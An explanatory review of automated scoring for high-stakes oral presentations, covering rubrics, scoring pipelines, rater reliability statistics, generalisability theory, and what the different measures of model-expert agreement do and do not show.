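# Automated scoring of high-stakes oral presentations: validity, reliability and fairness

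## What is being scored, and how does a model learn to score it?

Automated scoring of oral presentations uses machine-learning models to predict the marks that experts would give a talk. Usually, a candidate speaks for a few minutes to a camera or a panel. Expert raters, who have training or experience in judging talks, then fill in a rubric, a scoring sheet that lists the criteria of a good presentation and the marks available for each. Developers collect many recordings with their marks and use them to train a scoring model, which predicts a rubric score from a recording or a transcript. The model can then score talks that no expert has watched.

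A presentation is high-stakes when its score has direct and serious consequences for the speaker. A practice talk that a student uploads for feedback is low-stakes, but the same talk would be high-stakes if the mark decided whether the student graduates.

Professional certification is one such use, as in a Taiwanese exam for school principals. *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a grading platform, lists medical licensing exams and teaching practicums among the settings where evaluators already score a performance with a rubric. Employers assess recorded video interviews in a similar way, and companies such as HireVue and Vervoe sell software for this. Universities mark class presentations, and language examiners mark spoken answers. Language testing already has automated markers. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and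 Knill, 2026; "L2" means second language) describes two of them, SpeechRater and the marker for the Linguaskill Speaking test.

Interview answers and language-test responses differ from presentations. A language examiner assesses how well someone speaks English, but a fluent speaker can still give a muddled talk. Researchers have studied presentations less than these related tasks, so the best available evidence often comes from those tasks and applies only partly to presentations.

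### The rubric

American college teachers have a widely used example in the Public Speaking Competence Rubric (PSCR). In the version that Schreiber (2010) published as *Public Speaking Rubric*, it has nine core criteria: topic, introduction, organisation, supporting material, conclusion, word choice, vocal expression, nonverbal behaviour and adaptation to the audience. Teachers can add two more, for visual aids and for persuasion. The rater gives each criterion 0 to 4 points, with a short description of what each level looks like. Four of the criteria, in shortened form:

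| Criterion | Advanced (4) | Basic (2) | Deficient (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Clear, separate main points tied to the thesis; effective transitions | Pattern partly visible; main points overlap; weak transitions | No pattern; information seems to come at random |
| Supporting material | Varied, credible, cited sources behind every key point | Adequate mix of material; unclear citations | No material, or no citations |
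| Vocal expression | Varied, natural and enthusiastic; no fillers | Some variation; clear and audible; few fillers | Inaudible or monotone; distracting fillers |
| Nonverbal behaviour | Natural posture, gestures and eye contact; great poise | Some reliance on notes; adequate eye contact | Eyes mostly down; nervous gestures |

A machine could count some of this, such as fillers, but much of it calls for judgement. Two careful people can disagree about whether enthusiasm sounds natural, and judging what is "credible" requires some knowledge of the subject.

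For higher education more broadly, Van Ginkel, Laurentzen and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing oral presentation performance*, built a rubric from earlier instruments and tested its validity with 38 higher-education professionals. It has 11 criteria, each scored on a five-point scale, covering content, structure, interaction with the audience, and delivery. They designed it for classroom feedback and noted that users may need to adapt the criteria to the speaker's field. An examining body that uses the rubric to decide who passes therefore needs separate evidence that it is valid for that purpose.

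The most important distinction for automated scoring is between content (what the speaker says and how coherent the argument is) and delivery (voice, gaze, gesture, posture). Rubrics differ widely in how much weight they give each. In the PSCR core, only vocal expression and nonverbal behaviour are plainly about delivery, so with equal weights they supply 8 of the 36 available points. Blevins, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *The Development and Test of the Public Speaking Competency Rubric+*, thought one nonverbal item was too few and expanded the rubric to include ten. Sümer, Beyan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Presentation Competence using Multimodal Nonverbal Behavioral Cues*, trained their models on only the six items about body language and voice from a 22-item German rubric. They call the output "presentation competence", but a speaker with confident gestures and a poor argument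 could score well on it.

The division doesn't cover everything either. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (Becerra, Cobos and Daza, 2026) uses an undergraduate rubric that has a section for slide design and counts the handling of questions and mastery of the topic as part of the presenter's performance. A recording that stops before the questions contains no evidence of how the presenter handled them.

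Raters may also give one overall mark. In *A Preliminary Investigation of the Factors Related to the Design and Scoring* (Roohr, Burkander and Mao, 2018), a small study of speaking tasks for college students, two raters marked webcam talks of two or four minutes for content, delivery and overall performance. An overall mark need not equal the sum of the parts, since a talk can impress a rater even when its separate elements look ordinary.

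### From recording to score

Suen and Hung (2026) describe a complete pipeline for presentation videos in *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback*. They built the pipeline for coaching, where the stakes are low, but an exam would need the same steps.

The data came from videos of 120 instructors from three Taiwanese online-course platforms. Three experts from a pool of about 30 rated each video from 1 to 5 on seven items: topic, content, clarity, voice, eye contact, nonverbal expressiveness and an overall rating. Software then removed the silences and divided the rest into 10,360 overlapping two-second clips.

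Whisper, a speech recogniser, turned the speech into text. Every later judgement about wording depends on that transcript. If Whisper transcribes a word wrongly, the scoring model receives a word that the speaker never said.

The next step was feature extraction, which turns each clip into numbers. Suen and Hung computed 203 numbers for the voice, including measures of pitch and the sound spectrum, and 3,780 for the face, based on the positions and movements of landmarks around the eyes, brows and lips. Seven described eye movement. Another 384 came from a language model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar numbers. Other teams choose different features. Sümer and colleagues, for example, also tracked 15 body joints, which captures arm movements that a close-up of the face misses.

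Training is the step where the expert marks come in. Suen and Hung used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting errors that the earlier trees left. They trained a separate model for each of the seven items. During training, the computer adjusts a model so that its predictions come close to the marks. Gao and colleagues give the standard measure of closeness for spoken-language markers, the mean squared error:

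$$\text{MSE} = \frac{(m_1 - p_1)^2 + (m_2 - p_2)^2 + \dots + (m_n - p_n)^2}{n}$$

Here $m_1$ is the examiner's mark for the first recording, $p_1$ is the model's prediction for it, and $n$ is the number of recordings. If the examiner gave 3, a prediction of 2.5 adds 0.25 to the sum and a prediction of 1 adds 4, so large misses dominate the sum.

The experts marked whole videos, and each two-second clip inherited the mark of its video. This shortcut seems reasonable for a steady habit such as a lively voice, but it is harder to defend for the soundness of an argument, which two seconds can rarely show. Sümer and colleagues faced the same problem when they divided three-minute talks into 16-second segments, and they compared the results with those from features of the entire video.

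The last step is testing, and developers must ensure that no speaker appears in both the training and the test data. Otherwise, the model can learn to recognise a person's face or voice and repeat the mark that went with it, without learning anything about presenting. Suen and Hung avoided this by dividing the data by speaker, using 70% for training, 15% for choosing between versions of the model, and 15% for the final test. Fifteen per cent of 120 speakers is only 18 people, so for judging how the model scores new speakers, the dataset is far smaller than its 10,360 clips suggest.

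### Three designs

The system just described is a feature-based model, in which people decide which properties of the recording to measure and the model learns how to weigh them. Developers can inspect these features, but each one is only a proxy for something the examiner attends to. Gao and colleagues give the example of a word count taken from an automatic transcript, which approximates the number of words the candidate really spoke. They also point out that qualities such as the coherence of a longer stretch of speech are very hard to capture this way. Some newer systems do without hand-built features. Developers take a neural network that has already learned general patterns of speech or text and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on recordings or transcripts with examiners' marks. The network then forms its own internal features, which are unnamed and difficult to inspect.

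A prompted language model works from written instructions. In *Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI*, Harsh, Prince and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 students who each explained a technical idea to a lay audience in about two minutes. They gave general-purpose language models an adapted PSCR, one criterion at a time, and asked for a score from 0 to 4 with a brief reason. For the criteria on content, the model received only the transcript. For voice and movement, it also received written descriptions, such as "high" pitch or "upright" posture, for every ten seconds of the talk. They did not train the models on expert marks and used the marks only to check the output. *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs* (2025) takes the same approach in language testing, using proficiency descriptions originally written for human raters as the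 instructions.

The score then depends on what information is kept when the talk is converted to text. Harsh and colleagues labelled a speaker's pitch "high" when it fell in the top quarter of that speaker's own values and "low" when it fell in the bottom quarter. A monotonous speaker and an animated one therefore get about the same share of highs and lows. The labels can show where in a talk the voice rises but not how much, even though the rubric's item on voice is about vocal variety.

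A speech language model avoids that translation because it takes the audio directly. In *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (2026), a study of second-language speech, an encoder converts sound into an internal representation, and a language model trained to follow instructions turns this representation into scores. "Zero-shot" means that the model receives instructions but no marked examples. Developers can also fine-tune such a model on expert marks, as in *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026), whose model gives a written rationale along with the score. The rationale helps a reviewer check a mark against the recording, but the model generates that text too, so a plausible explanation does not establish which cues produced the score.

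Video models extend the approach to what a camera records. Shakur and colleagues' platform, which grew out of medical education rather than public speaking, sends video directly to a multimodal model, which accepts images and sound as well as text. For each criterion, the model returns a score, the supporting evidence and a rationale. Every score is provisional until a human reviewer accepts or overrides it. The designers' principle that a model should never score what it cannot perceive is a useful check on any of these systems. For example, a model that receives only a transcript has no basis for scoring eye contact.

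### What the score is supposed to mean

Testing specialists use the term "construct" for the ability that a score is meant to measure. Here the construct is skill in presenting, which *Fostering Oral Presentation Competence in Higher Education* (van Ginkel, 2019) defines broadly as the knowledge, skills and attitudes needed to speak in public. Van Ginkel measures these separately, and a rubric captures only the observed performance. A recording of one talk is therefore a sample of part of the construct.

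Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so it is not a property of the model itself. The same scores might be good enough to help a learner decide which talk to rehearse again, but not nearly good enough to justify refusing someone a licence.

Reliability is the extent to which scores would stay the same with other raters, on other occasions or in repeated runs. High reliability does not guarantee validity. A program that scored talks only by their length would give the same file the same score every time, but its scores would be a poor measure of speaking ability.

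The true score of a presentation is the average mark it would get from a very large number of comparable raters. Nobody can observe it, but it can be estimated. If three raters give a talk 3, 3 and 4, their average of 3.3 is an estimate, and another three might have averaged 2.7. The word "true" can mislead, because the score reflects only the opinion of raters of that kind. If they all overrate confident voices, a confident speaker's true score will be higher than the presentation deserves.

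Fairness requires that scores mean the same thing for different groups, so that equally skilled speakers can expect equal marks whatever their accent or disability. The main threat to fairness is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being measured, such as a cheap microphone. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the field's reference work, is produced jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two partner organisations. It covers fairness in its opening part and gives it the same standing as validity and reliability, according to AERA's slides on the *Standards*.

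With these terms it is possible to say exactly what a model learns from expert marks. Think of the mark that a rater gives as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{mark} = s + b + e$$

Here $s$ is the mark the speaker's skill deserves, $b$ is a bias the raters share, and $e$ is random error that varies by rater and day. A model that minimises squared error over many recordings moves towards the average mark for each kind of recording, in which $e$ largely cancels out but $b$ remains. If raters as a group took half a point off for a certain accent, and the accent were audible in the recording, the model would reduce its error by taking off half a point too. Using more raters of the same kind would reduce $e$ but not $b$, so training on marks can at best yield a good estimate of the true score, $s + b$.

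Gao and colleagues describe the aim of spoken-language markers as estimating the examiner's judgement of the response. *Enhancing presentation skills* (Hummel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a review of automated feedback systems, likewise defines accuracy by how well the output matches expert judgement and preset criteria. A language model prompted with the rubric still depends on raters. Developers don't give it the raters' marks, but when they choose between models or prompts, they usually keep the one that agrees best with the experts. The model also has tendencies of its own from the text it was trained on.

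## How consistent are expert raters, and is a model more consistent?

Developers can check a scoring model only against further marks from experts, and every mark contains some random error. This error limits what a model can learn and how accurate it can appear in a test. For presentations, the error is often large and varies greatly between criteria.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL English test, measured rater agreement for a possible public-speaking assessment. Joe, Kitchen and colleagues (2015), in *A Prototype Public Speaking Skills Assessment*, recorded 17 speakers on four tasks and had expert and non-expert raters mark the videos with the PSCR. All the raters had long experience of scoring tests, and the experts had also taught and evaluated oral communication. Some of the results, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means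 none:

| What the raters marked | Inter-rater reliability |
|---|---|
| Word choice | 0.23 |
| Persuasion | 0.41 |
| Overall impression | 0.63 |
| Visual aids | 0.65 |
| Vocal expression | 0.75 |

The top figure is uncertain, because the same summary gives the range across all criteria as 0.23 to 0.71. It is clearer that raters agreed best on what they could see or hear directly and worst on what they had to interpret. Even the experts had trouble agreeing about word choice and persuasion. A model trained on such marks therefore has the least dependable examples for the criteria that need the most judgement. Joe and colleagues concluded that the tasks, the rubric and the training all needed significant work before anyone used the assessment on a large scale.

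Agreement can look better when researchers report it in points. *Reliability of a seminar grading rubric in a grand rounds course* (MacLaughlin, Fike and colleagues, 2010) compared the percentage grades that pairs of faculty members gave to 252 pharmacy seminars, each about 40 minutes long. The two grades differed by 4.5 points on average, and 92.5% of the pairs were within 10 points. In the worst case, one grader gave 96 and the other 76. Whether a 4.5-point gap is small depends on how widely the students' grades are spread. If nearly everyone scores between 85 and 95, it could move a student past much of the class.

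### What averaging several raters does

The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes the spread of speakers into account. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between speakers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{speakers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{speakers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. *Examining Rater Reliability When Using an Analytical Rubric for Oral Presentation Assessments* (Limgomolvilas and Sukserm, 2025) reports the ICC for recorded talks by 28 Thai engineering students. Each talk lasted three to four minutes and covered a technical subject for a lay audience. Two teachers with more than five years on the course marked content, delivery and visuals. The ICC was 0.575 for a single teacher's marks and 0.730 for the average of the two teachers' marks.

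Averaging helps because the differences between speakers remain while independent errors partly cancel out. With $k$ raters, the error variance shrinks to $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}/k$. Putting that into the ICC gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability $r_k$ of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability $r_1$ of one:

$$r_k = \frac{k \, r_1}{1 + (k-1)\, r_1}$$

For the two teachers it gives 2 × 0.575 / 1.575 = 0.730, the figure that Limgomolvilas and Sukserm reported. For three it gives:

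$$r_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.575}{1 + 2 \times 0.575} = \frac{1.725}{2.15} = 0.80$$

A second rater adds about 0.16 to reliability and a third only 0.07. Ten raters would reach 0.93. The estimate for one rater is uncertain because it is based on only 28 talks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.78. The reliability of three raters could therefore be between 0.52 and 0.91.

The formula assumes that the raters are comparable and that their errors are independent. The two teachers in the Thai study had helped to develop the course and the task, so they may well have shared preferences. In the sum $s + b + e$, a preference shared by all the raters belongs to $b$, and it is included in the ICC as a difference between speakers. The Thai figures also match a version of the ICC that is unaffected by a constant difference in strictness, so it would have been the same if one teacher had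 marked everyone two points lower. This version is acceptable for ranking students but not for deciding who has reached a pass mark.

Some raters are much more consistent. In *CARE Model Assessment for school-age children who stutter*, two clinicians rated the communication competence of 27 children, and their ICC for oral presentations was 0.84. Reliability also depends on the group of speakers. The same raters with the same errors will get a higher ICC when the speakers differ more, so an examining body can't assume that another study's figure applies to its own candidates.

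Cronbach's alpha is another common measure of the reliability of a combined score. For $k$ raters:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the raters' separate variances}}{\text{variance of their total}}\right)$$

If the raters' marks rise and fall together, the variance of their total is much larger than the sum of their separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the marks are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0. Alpha describes the combined score, so a large panel can have a very high alpha even when any two of its members agree poorly.

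Researchers also calculate alpha across the criteria in a rubric. MacLaughlin and colleagues' alpha of 0.826 is an example. It means that students who scored well on some of the 15 items tended to score well on the others. A grader who formed a general impression and marked every item to match it would also produce a high alpha, whether or not a second grader agreed.

### Speakers, raters and tasks

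The formulas so far put all the error in a mark into a single term, whereas generalisability theory has a separate term for each source of error. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), from the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives the classical equation as $X = T + E$, where $X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true score and $E$ the error, and the newer one as $X = T + E_1 + E_2 + \dots$.

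In a presentation exam, the sources of variance in scores include raters, because some are stricter than others, and tasks, because some topics are harder. They also include interactions. A rater may like a particular speaker more than other raters do, and a speaker may do well on one topic and badly on another. A generalisability study estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study uses these estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, such as one with fewer raters and more talks.

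In Limgomolvilas and Sukserm's analysis, differences between students accounted for 37.5% of the variance, and overall differences in strictness between the two teachers accounted for only 0.2%. Another 18.1% came from students being better on some criteria than on others. The largest error component was the residual (32.5%), which mixes random error with cases where a teacher judged one student unusually on one criterion.

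Their decision study predicted a reliability of 0.87 for a single rater and 0.97 for five, and they concluded that one rater is probably enough. This looks too optimistic because the error term includes the interaction between students and raters but leaves out the residual. Adding the residual, spread over the three criteria, lowers the estimate for one rater to about 0.69. The same study's ICC for a single teacher was even lower.

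The Thai students gave only one talk each, so nobody could tell a good speaker from a speaker who happened to have a good day. Byrd and Peeters (2021), in *Initial Validation Evidence for Clinical Case Presentations by Student Pharmacists*, could separate the two. Thirty students each presented five patient cases and defended their treatment plans before one or two of 15 pharmacists. The predicted reliabilities of the total score were:

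| | One presentation | Three presentations | Five presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater for each | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Two raters for each | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Adding four more presentations doubled the reliability, while adding a second rater made almost no difference, mainly because students did well on some cases and poorly on others. The raters changed from case to case, so each additional presentation also added a new rater. But since a second rater on the same presentation added so little, most of the gain probably came from the presentations themselves.

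In a study of only eight students, Roohr and colleagues found that an assessment of webcam talks needs at least two tasks for satisfactory reliability. *Dependability of Scores for a New ESL Speaking Test* (Lee, 2005) found that adding tasks to a spoken-English test was a more efficient way to make scores dependable than adding ratings of each response.

A perfect scoring model would remove rater error, but the mark would still be based on one talk. If candidates would have performed differently on another topic or another day, an exam with a single presentation remains unreliable however good the marker is. Automated marking may help indirectly, because an examining body that pays less for each mark could ask for more talks.

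### Eighty raters and one model

Enough raters can pin down the true score of a single recording almost exactly. Nobody seems to have done this for presentations, but *The ICNALE Global Rating Archives* (Ishikawa, 2024) did it for short speeches in English. Eighty people rated each of its 140 speeches, nearly all by Asian college students. Each speech is the first 90 seconds of a role-play in which a student tries to persuade a supervisor to let them keep a part-time job. The raters heard only the audio. They gave an overall mark and marks from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency, accuracy and logicality.

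Ishikawa wanted the collective judgement of varied English users, not just experts, so 39 of the 80 raters were English teachers and the others worked in business or taught other subjects. Twelve had never rated a speech before. The raters' training consisted of a written guide and an online test. Ishikawa also told them to keep their average mark between 4 and 6 and their marks reasonably spread out, which removed much of the difference in strictness between raters.

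In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) found that the rank-order correlation for fluency marks averaged 0.39 between two raters and 0.62 between one rater and the panel average. Alpha for the average of all 80 raters was much higher, at 0.979, because averaging more raters increases reliability. Uehara estimates the reliability of one rater at 0.37. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that gives a reliability of 0.98 for 80 raters but only 0.64 for three, and it would take seven to pass 0.80.

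Uehara then built a scoring model and tested it on 130 of the speeches, leaving out the four native speakers and six recordings that were no longer available. The first part measures five things: the share of time spent in silence, the average number of words between pauses, the speech rate, the frequency of long pauses, and a speech recogniser's confidence in each word. Uehara used earlier research to set in advance whether each measure should raise or lower the score. The model puts the five on a common scale and averages them. The second part is a language model, DeepSeek-chat, which reads the transcript with information about pauses and gives a fluency score. Uehara fitted neither part to the raters' marks.

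The five measurements correlated with the consensus at 0.764 alone and at 0.818 when combined with the language model's score. The combined result was better than that of 81% of the individual raters, though the best rater reached 0.88. A second method of separating the student's voice from the interviewer's gave a lower result, about 0.78. Uehara, who works for the company Aflo Technologies, both designed and tested the system, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result concerns fluency in a role-play, and a presentation exam also assesses much besides fluency.

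The model's advantage over individual raters is also less impressive than it sounds. The average rater's 0.62 is lower than the median rater's 0.73 because some raters agreed very poorly with everyone else. A certification exam would normally use several raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three or four raters from this archive would track the true scores about as well as Uehara's model does. Two would be enough if they were as consistent as the two teachers in the Thai study.

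Uehara also found that the five measurements of timing and word recognition correlated at 0.69 with the consensus on logicality, although none of them measures logic. Across the ten criteria, the average rater's correlation with the consensus was between 0.57 and 0.62. So a program that can't follow an argument appears to match the consensus on logicality better than the average rater does. This is possible because fluent students also tended to get high marks for logic, and because a single rater's marks contain so much random error.

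### The ceiling that rater error sets

Rater error also makes good models look worse than they are. Suppose a model predicts every true score $T$ exactly, and developers compare its predictions with observed marks $Y = T + e$. The error $e$ is random, so the model can't predict it. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the highest correlation that such a model can reach:

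$$r_{\max} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,\, T+e)}{\sigma_T \, \sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T \, \sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\text{reliability of } Y}$$

Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. The second step holds because the error is unrelated to the true score. The last step holds because reliability is the true-score variance divided by the variance of the observed marks, $\sigma_T^2 / \sigma_Y^2$.

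Uto adds a lower target, for a model whose errors are as large as a single rater's. Its correlation with the observed marks would be $\sqrt{r_1 \times r_k}$, where $r_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $r_k$ is that of the average used as the benchmark. The following table applies both formulas to the Thai presentations and the fluency marks in Ishikawa's archive. The last column gives Uto's results for essays by English learners. These results use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The same ceiling applies approximately to QWK.

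| Comparison | Thai talks, average of 2 raters | Archive, average of 80 raters | Essays, average of 2 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| A model as error-prone as one rater, with the average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A perfect model, with the average | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

As the table shows, a model could achieve far higher agreement than two human raters do with each other, though many developers treat the human figure as the limit. When two raters are compared, each set of marks contains one person's error. When a perfect model is compared with an average of raters' marks, only the average contains error, and averaging has already reduced it. Uto fine-tuned a standard language model on the essays, and it reached 0.54. This is less than a model with one rater's errors should get, and far below the possible 0.82, but a developer could still announce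 that the model had surpassed humans because 0.54 is higher than the agreement between two raters.

The same correlation can therefore mean different things. A correlation of 0.80 with the average of the two teachers in the Thai study would be close to the maximum, while 0.80 with the 80-rater consensus would be clearly below it. Some researchers adjust for this with PRMSE, which estimates how closely a model's scores match the true scores. All such corrections need a good estimate of reliability, which small studies can't provide. Given the confidence interval from the 28 Thai talks, the maximum for two raters could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.94.

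Uto also warns that the formulas assume independent errors. If raters share a bias, a model that has learned it can reach the calculated ceiling, but an ideal model that ignores it can't, because the bias affects the observed marks. Agreement close to the ceiling therefore isn't evidence that the marks are fair.

### Is the model itself consistent?

A trained feature-based model gives the same score every time it receives the same file, which is an advantage over human raters, whose scores vary. A language model's scores may also vary, because it generates each word partly at random, but developers can reduce the variation by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness.

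Giving the same file the same score every time is only a small part of reliability. A model that does this is like a rater who agrees with their own earlier marks, and such a rater can still disagree with colleagues. In *The Reliability and Validity of Speech-Language Pathologists’ Estimations of Intelligibility in Dysarthria*, a study of how well professionals judge the clarity of disordered speech, pathologists' two ratings of the same speakers correlated at 0.87, but the ICC between one pathologist and another was only 0.54.

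For language models, the equivalent of a different rater is a different model or a different wording of the instructions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial for applied linguists, uses generalisability theory to separate these sources of error. In its example, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time, and raters judge how appropriate each request is on a scale from 0 to 5, so the task is a written request rather than an oral presentation. The data are simulated, and Kishore chose the size of each source of error in advance, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence of how any real model behaves.

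In the simulation, three language models score every request under four versions of the instructions, five times each, which makes 7,200 scores. The versions contain the same rubric and differ only in details such as the order of the descriptions. Repeated runs with one model and one version agree at 0.91 to 0.94, a level that most researchers would call excellent. The picture changes when other models and wordings count as equally acceptable raters:

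$$\frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.74$$

The numerator is the variance between requests. The four terms added in the denominator are the sources of error that change the ranking. Of these, 0.052 arises because different wordings favour different requests, 0.154 because different models favour different requests, and 0.072 from particular combinations of model and wording. The last, 0.108, is variation between runs, and is the only one that a developer can detect by running the same prompt again.

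Repeating the same scoring run therefore improves reliability only slightly. Averaging five runs raises it from 0.74 to 0.78, whereas averaging four scores from two models and two prompt wordings raises it to 0.88. If the scores decide who passes, differences in severity also matter, and the reliability of a single score is 0.67 rather than 0.74. Average scores in the simulation range from 2.41 to 2.97 between models, so a candidate near the pass mark could pass or fail depending on which model was used.

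Uehara's experiment provides a little evidence from real speech. Uehara gave the same language model the same words with three different descriptions of the pauses: overall statistics, the length of each pause at the place where it occurred, and those lengths with advice on which pauses matter most. The model's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.77, 0.71 and 0.69, respectively. With 130 speeches, these differences could be due to chance. Individual speakers may still have received different scores under each prompt, since two prompts can lead to different mistakes equally often.

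Averaging over models and wordings can't remove an error that they all share. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every language model reward longer requests more than the human raters did. The averaged scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average, and neither the reliability figures nor the usual agreement statistics revealed the problem. Human raters can also be consistently wrong. In Feng, Joe and colleagues' *A Proof-of-Concept Study on Scoring Oral Presentation Videos in Higher Education* (2019), novice raters who read only transcripts of ten talks were consistent with one another, but their scores correlated only weakly with the criterion scores.

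Presentations add sources of variation that a written task doesn't have. A different microphone or a noisier room can change the measured pitch, the pauses and the transcript. To measure these effects, an examining body could have each candidate give at least two talks, record every talk on two devices at once, and score all the recordings with several prompts and model versions. Comparing the two recordings of the same talk would isolate the effect of the equipment, because the performance is identical. Comparing a candidate's talks would show how much the score depends on the occasion.

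An examining body that always uses one fixed set of models can make the narrower claim that its scores reflect what those models would give. Kishore calculates that the reliability of the full set of three models and four wordings then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, because disagreement with other models no longer counts as error. But the claim holds only while the models stay the same, and companies update commercial models without notice. Kishore advises researchers to record the model version and date and to keep the raw output. An examining body would also need to keep the recordings, so that staff could rescore old talks after an update and check whether candidates from different years had faced the same standard.

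## What does agreement between a model and the experts show?

Studies of scoring models usually report agreement with the experts as a single number. The same scores can look perfect on one measure and worthless on another, so the choice of measure matters.

### One set of marks, five statistics

Suppose experts give five speakers 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 marks, and a model gives each speaker 10 marks more. The model ranks the speakers in the same order as the experts. But if the pass mark is 75, the experts pass three speakers and the model passes four.

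Exact agreement is the share of speakers who get the same score from the model and the experts, which here is zero. It is easy to understand, but it treats a one-mark difference the same as a thirty-mark difference, and some matches occur by luck. Many studies also report adjacent agreement, which includes scores one point apart. On a rubric that runs from 0 to 4, a program that gave everyone a 2 would meet this standard for every speaker except those the experts scored 0 or 4.

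The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(P,\, Y)}{\sigma_P \, \sigma_Y}$$

Here $P$ is the model's score, $Y$ is the experts' mark, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the speakers' ranks. Both correlations are 1 in the example, because adding a constant to every score changes neither. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) therefore argue in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* that correlations are suited to checking whether a system ranks work correctly, but that a system that awards grades needs a measure of agreement.

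The standardised mean difference (SMD) catches the extra 10 marks:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\mu_P - \mu_Y}{\sigma_Y} = \frac{85 - 75}{10} = 1.0$$

Each $\mu$ is an average, so the SMD does not measure whether individual speakers received the right marks. If a model gave the same set of marks as the experts but assigned them to different speakers, the SMD would still be zero.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends on both the order and the level of the scores:

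$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of speakers to whom the model gave score $i$ and the experts gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share one would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated, and $N$ is the number of points on the scale. The weight $w_{ij}$ makes a miss of two points count four times as much as a miss of one. Uto uses a form that is easier to interpret:

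$$\text{QWK} \approx r \times \frac{2\,\sigma_P\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + (\mu_P - \mu_Y)^2}$$

For the five speakers this gives 1 × 200/300 = 0.67. The fraction is never greater than 1, so QWK is never higher than a positive correlation, and it is lower whenever the averages or the spreads differ.

PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, compares the model's squared errors with those from giving every speaker the average mark. It is defined in terms of true scores, so this example assumes that the experts' marks contain no error. The model ranks the speakers perfectly but is 10 marks off for each of them, so its mean squared error is 100. Giving everyone the average mark of 75 also produces a mean squared error of 100, the variance of the experts' marks. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 100/100 = 0, which means that the model's marks are no more accurate overall than giving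 everyone 75.

The table includes two more invented models. The first swaps the two weakest speakers' marks with each other and does the same for the two strongest. The second moves every speaker's mark halfway to the average.

| | Adds 10 marks | Swaps neighbours | Halves the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 70, 80, 85, 90, 100 | 70, 60, 75, 90, 80 | 67.5, 72.5, 75, 77.5, 82.5 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% | 20% |
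| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| SMD | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| PRMSE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Passes at 75 (experts: 3) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Passes at 80 (experts: 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The model that swaps neighbours has the lowest correlation, but it passes exactly the right people at either pass mark. A single prize would go to the wrong speaker under this model and to the right one under the model that adds 10 marks.

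A correct rank order is enough when an organisation wants the top few from one pool, such as the finalists of a competition, and the same model scores everyone under the same conditions. Applying a fixed standard, such as the pass mark of a certification exam, also requires accurate marks, as does comparing candidates scored by different versions of the model. Developers can easily correct a constant error by subtracting the extra 10 marks once a comparison with expert marks has revealed them, but subtraction doesn't correct a wrong order.

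Real models also narrow the spread of marks. A model that minimises squared error predicts closer to the average whenever a mark is uncertain. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide that covers spoken and performance tasks as well as writing, describes a writing test in which the human marks had a standard deviation of 0.96 and the automated scores only 0.70. The raters gave the lowest and highest marks more often than the program did. Such a program passes too few people when the pass mark is well above the average and too many when it is well below.

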